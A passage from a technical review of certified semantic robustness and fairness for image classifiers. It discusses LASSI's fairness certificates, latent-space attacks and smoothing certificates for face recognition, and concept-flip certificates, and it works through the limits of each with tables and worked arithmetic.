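Moving by t·a changes the score by 0.5·t − 0.5·t = 0, so the classifier gets a fairness certificate for every face and every ε. Yet two people with the same hair, one unit apart in skin tone, get scores 0.5 apart, so the darker-skinned one may be turned down for skin tone alone. LASSI's fairness loss is zero for this classifier and also for one that ignores both skin and hair. Training could even turn a classifier that used only hair into this one, since the bias against dark skin cancels the effect of the leak.

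The certificate shows that this classifier treats people equally when they differ in skin and hair together in a fixed ratio, but no regulator would ask for that. An auditor who tested the classifier on photographs matched for hair would find the discrimination at once.

If the vector also changes the smile, a perfect smile detector fails the fairness test, because its answer should change when the person on the segment stops smiling. LASSI's training then pushes the detector towards the wrong answer.

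Peychev and colleagues tried several ways of computing the vector, and the results suggest that leaks of this kind matter. The table gives the certified share for pale skin and the smile detector. The middle column is for ordinary training, and the last column is for training with extra generated pictures from S(x) but without LASSI's fairness loss.

| How the vector is computed | Standard training | With generated pictures |
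|---|---|---|
| Difference of average codes | 0.6 | 12.2 |
| Perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary | 34.0 | 90.3 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues' method, which allows for correlation with smiling | 89.0 | 92.4 |

The detector hardly differs between the rows, and the "fairness" rises from 0.6% to 89.0% because the definition of a similar person changes. The average-based vector may contain a good deal of smile, so that removing the smile removes most of the problem. Length probably doesn't explain the difference between the first two rows, because the average-based vector is 11.5 long and the test moved 10 units along the perpendicular one. But the detector can also score as fair because a vector barely changes the skin. Nobody measured the skin tone, hair or age of the faces along these three lines, so the table can't distinguish a cleaner vector from a weaker one.

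### The check on rendered shapes

CelebA has no pictures of one person with different skin colours, so Peychev and colleagues used 3D Shapes for a test with known factors. This dataset contains rendered scenes that vary in six factors, including the object's colour and the orientation of the view. Orientation stood in for skin tone, and the network had to predict the object's colour. They trained it on a biased selection where the first five colours appeared only in orientations 1 to 7 and the other five only in orientations 9 to 15.

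The ordinary network learned the bias. It named 32.0% of colours correctly, and its answer changed across the 15 true orientations for 69.3% of test scenes. LASSI named every colour correctly and certified 81.3% of the scenes. Its answer changed across the true orientations in only one of the 300 scenes (0.3%), and it had certified none of that scene's 15 views.

The certificates therefore agreed with the real pictures, but only one case in the test could have exposed a bad certificate. The test was also easier than skin tone because the vectors came from the full data set, where orientation and colour are unrelated, so averaging did not mix colour into the orientation vectors. The region combined 49 vectors, one for each pair of orientations on either side of the middle, whereas the CelebA experiments used one vector per attribute. A harder test would compute the vectors from the biased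 selection, so that the orientation vectors included colour. It would show whether certificates still agree with real pictures when attributes are mixed in this way, as they probably are in photographs of celebrities.

### Five directions and a limit on identity

LASSI left out glasses because a partial pair isn't plausible and one can check a face with and without them. Face recognition has to cope with glasses, age, pose and expression at the same time. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) varied all of them together in StyleGAN's space W, along the five InterFaceGAN directions that Shen and colleagues published. Their 2023 workshop version, *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, explains that they used a GAN, even though diffusion models produce better images, because its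 latent space is well studied and it needs less computing.

A unit step along "smile" and a unit step along "gender" don't change a face by comparable amounts, so a plain ball in the five coordinates would make no sense. Pérez and colleagues instead gave each attribute its own limit, the furthest a face can move in that direction and still, in their judgement, show the same person. The limits are 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.8 for smile and 0.2 for gender. With δᵢ as the move along direction i and εᵢ as its limit, the permitted region is

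*(δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1.*

This region is an ellipsoid, smaller than the box that the five limits define. If age moves to 60% of its limit, gender can move to at most 80% of its own. If all five attributes move by the same percentage of their limits, each can reach only about 45%.

The attack used gradient steps to search this region for a version of face A that the network matches to somebody else. It was tried on 5,000 faces from a gallery of 100,000 people generated by StyleGAN, with one picture each. The table shows the percentage of faces on which the attack succeeded, first with one attribute free to move and then with all five.

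| Network | Pose | Age | Gender | Smile | Glasses | Sum of the five | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 15.1 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 0.9 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 11.3 | 17.8 | 23.1 |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 24.3 | 29.0 |

Changing one attribute at a time made at most 6.2% of ArcFace's faces fail, and the figure is that high only if no face failed under two different attributes. At least another 8.9% failed only when attributes changed together, assuming that the one-attribute searches missed little. Five separate certificates, one per segment, could all succeed for such a face, which is the strongest argument in these results for certifying a joint region.

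### What joint variation costs

The limits fix only ten points, one at each end of the five axes. Many shapes fit those points, and they differ in how much joint change they contain. The table compares four regions. Its last column assumes that moving to the limit along any one direction also shifts some attribute outside the five, such as skin tone, by 0.1.

| Region | Volume, as a share of the box | Share of each limit when all five move equally | Largest shift in the unlisted attribute |
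|---|---|---|---|
| One segment | 0 | does not apply | 0.1 |
| Diamond, with flat faces between the ten points | 0.8% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Ellipsoid | 16% | 45% | 0.22 |
| Box | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |

The leaks of all five directions add up in the box. As with the box for the window portraits, a certificate over a wider region is safer to name, but a counterexample from it is harder to explain.

Leaks among the five listed attributes matter less. StyleGAN's age direction also adds glasses to some faces, so glasses may have caused some of the 1.1% of ArcFace failures for age. The joint region already lets glasses change, so this leak hardly affects a claim about all five attributes together, provided the change stays within the limit for glasses.

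Using the ellipsoid also assumes that changes to a person's appearance combine like perpendicular distances, so that a full change in age and a full change in gender together amount to 1.41 times the tolerable change. If the changes simply add up, the diamond is the right shape and the ellipsoid includes faces with up to 2.24 times the tolerable change. Pérez and colleagues chose the ellipsoid because it is the smallest one that passes through the limits, a geometric reason unrelated to how people recognize faces.

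### Is it still the same person?

Every face recognition result here depends on the modified face still showing the same person. The people in the gallery don't exist, so there are no second photographs to check this against. Pérez and colleagues set the five limits by looking at many generated faces, and used the same limits for everybody.

Age shows why that is a problem. They found that a step along the age direction changes a few features of an adult's face but rapidly changes several features of a child's, and that image quality drops sharply when the apparent age is close to a child's. Many of the attack's failures involved either children's faces or faces that had visible faults before the attack began. If a step of 0.5 makes a child look like a different child, a network is right to stop recognizing the first one.

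Gender is harder to interpret, since it isn't obvious how far a face can move along that direction and still count as the same person. They therefore set a small limit of 0.2. They reported that the networks were least sensitive to gender and smile, and called this a pleasant finding. For gender, the limit explains much of the result, because the attack could change the attribute only slightly. With a limit of 0.5, gender might have ranked much higher, but the faces might also have been different people.

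A second attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, gave a different ranking, with gender first for two of the three networks. This ranking deserves little weight because the attack found only three ArcFace failures inside the permitted region, where the gradient search had found 753, so its "smallest" changes were often far from the smallest. The paper reports more entanglement between attributes at larger distances and concludes that an attribute direction may be valid only locally.

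Shen and colleagues measured identity with a face recognition network, but this would be circular when face recognition is what is being tested. Human raters would be better, but even they may have no clear answer in a large gallery, because among a million faces some are bound to look like the same person. When the gallery grew from 5,000 to a million generated people, the share of faces that survived the attack fell from around 85% to around 70%.

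### The vote of strangers

For the certificate, Pérez and colleagues add random noise to the five coordinates and take the average of the network's answers. The answer provably stays the same for every move δ with

*√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ½·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),*

where Σ is the covariance of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the average scores of the best and second-best identities. If the noise in each direction is proportional to that attribute's limit, the certified region has the same shape as the permitted one.

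A ball with the same volume as the permitted region has a radius of 0.46. On the same scale, the average certified radius over 500 faces was 0.56 for ArcFace, and 0.49 and 0.44 for the two FaceNets. Averages this large can still include many faces with little or no certificate, and the paper describes the certified accuracy inside the region as remarkably low. It takes this as a demonstration that stronger attacks would fool the networks, but a missing certificate for the averaged classifier is not evidence of an attack on the original network.

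The noise creates a problem specific to identity. Suppose its standard deviation in each direction equals the limit, one of the settings tested. For the certificate to cover the whole permitted region, the correct person must then score about 84% on average. But with five coordinates, only about 4% of the noisy codes fall inside the region. By the chosen limits, the other 96% may no longer show the same person. Halving the noise brings 45% of the codes inside but raises the required score to 98%. A face recognition network that is properly sensitive to identity would do badly at either noise level. Each extra attribute makes this worse, whereas LASSI's first round of noise, along a single vector, mostly stays within its segment.

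### Latent distance and flipped concepts

Limits such as 0.5 and 0.2 are meant to express a change of meaning as a latent distance. *Interpretable but Fragile?* measures both the change and the distance. The generator has an extra layer that represents each named concept, such as a bird's markings, by a pair of numbers for "present" and "absent". Swapping the two numbers flips the concept. The experiments use 15 concepts for pictures of 200 bird species and 18 concepts for RIVAL-10, a set of ten easily distinguished classes.

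The study's latent certificate is a standard smoothing radius, and its concept certificate is a number of concept flips that can't change the vote. Suppose each concept flips at random with probability 0.2 and the winning label gets 99% of the votes. If an adversary permanently flips one concept, the state that had probability 0.2 now has probability 0.8. In the worst case, all the losing votes came from that state, so their share grows fourfold, from 1% to 4%. It grows to 16% with two flipped concepts and to 52%, a majority, with three, so the certificate is two concepts.

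Three measures describe what happens without a vote. The concept flip rate counts the concepts that change, the prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose label changes, and the third is how far the classifier's own concept scores move. The table shows the first two for random latent moves, using labels from an ordinary classifier.

| Length of the latent move | Birds: concepts flipped, of 15 | Birds: labels changed | RIVAL-10: concepts flipped, of 18 | RIVAL-10: labels changed |
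|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 42.2% | 0.7 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 74.6% | 2.1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 86.3% | 4.1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4.1 | 92.6% | 8.4 | 0.02% |

The same latent distance can change an image's meaning by different amounts in different generators. The bird and RIVAL-10 generators flip similar numbers of concepts up to a distance of 0.3. Beyond that, each step flips fewer concepts than the last for the birds and more for RIVAL-10, so by 0.8 the RIVAL-10 generator has flipped twice as many. A limit such as Pérez and colleagues' 0.5 would therefore have to be measured again for each generator, and probably for each direction and starting image.

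The certificates show the same mismatch. On RIVAL-10 the average certified radius reached 0.74, a distance at which a random move flips between four and eight concepts, while the concept certificate reached only about three flips. A user would be wrong to read the latent radius as "small changes of meaning", since almost half the named concepts can change within roughly that distance while the label stays the same.

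Part of the gap comes from the sampling. The certificates used 1,000 samples, and even a unanimous vote among them supports a winning share of only about 99.4%. By the argument above, this caps the concept certificate at one, two and four flips for flip probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The reported averages for the ordinary classifier were 1.0, 1.8 and 3.0, so for RIVAL-10 they reflect the number of samples nearly as much as the classifier. The latent radius has a similar cap, at about 2.5 times the noise level.

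Both certificates are very weak for the birds. The latent radius was at most 0.13, and in a separate test with ten concepts, at most 1.75% of 400 pictures had a certificate for even one flip. This isn't necessarily the classifier's fault, because two species may differ in a single marking. Flipping that concept can make the picture show another species, and then the label should change. Gender and identity pose the same problem, since the correct answer can change inside the region.

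Counting flips doesn't capture every change of meaning either. On the birds, latent moves that flipped 2.1 concepts changed 74.6% of the labels, while flipping two concepts directly changed 58.4%. The latent moves probably also alter things that none of the 15 concepts describes. On RIVAL-10, by contrast, ten direct flips changed 6.2% of the labels, while a latent move that flipped 8.4 concepts changed almost none. This may be because direct flips create combinations, such as an aeroplane with fur, that the generator rarely drew in training.

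Detectors identify the flips from the generator's concept layer, not from the finished picture. So if a swap meant to remove a bird's crest also changes the colour of its wing, it still counts as one flip. For a fairness test, flipping a "pale skin" concept would define a similar person more cleanly than moving along a vector, but somebody would still have to check the resulting pictures to see whether the hair had changed too.
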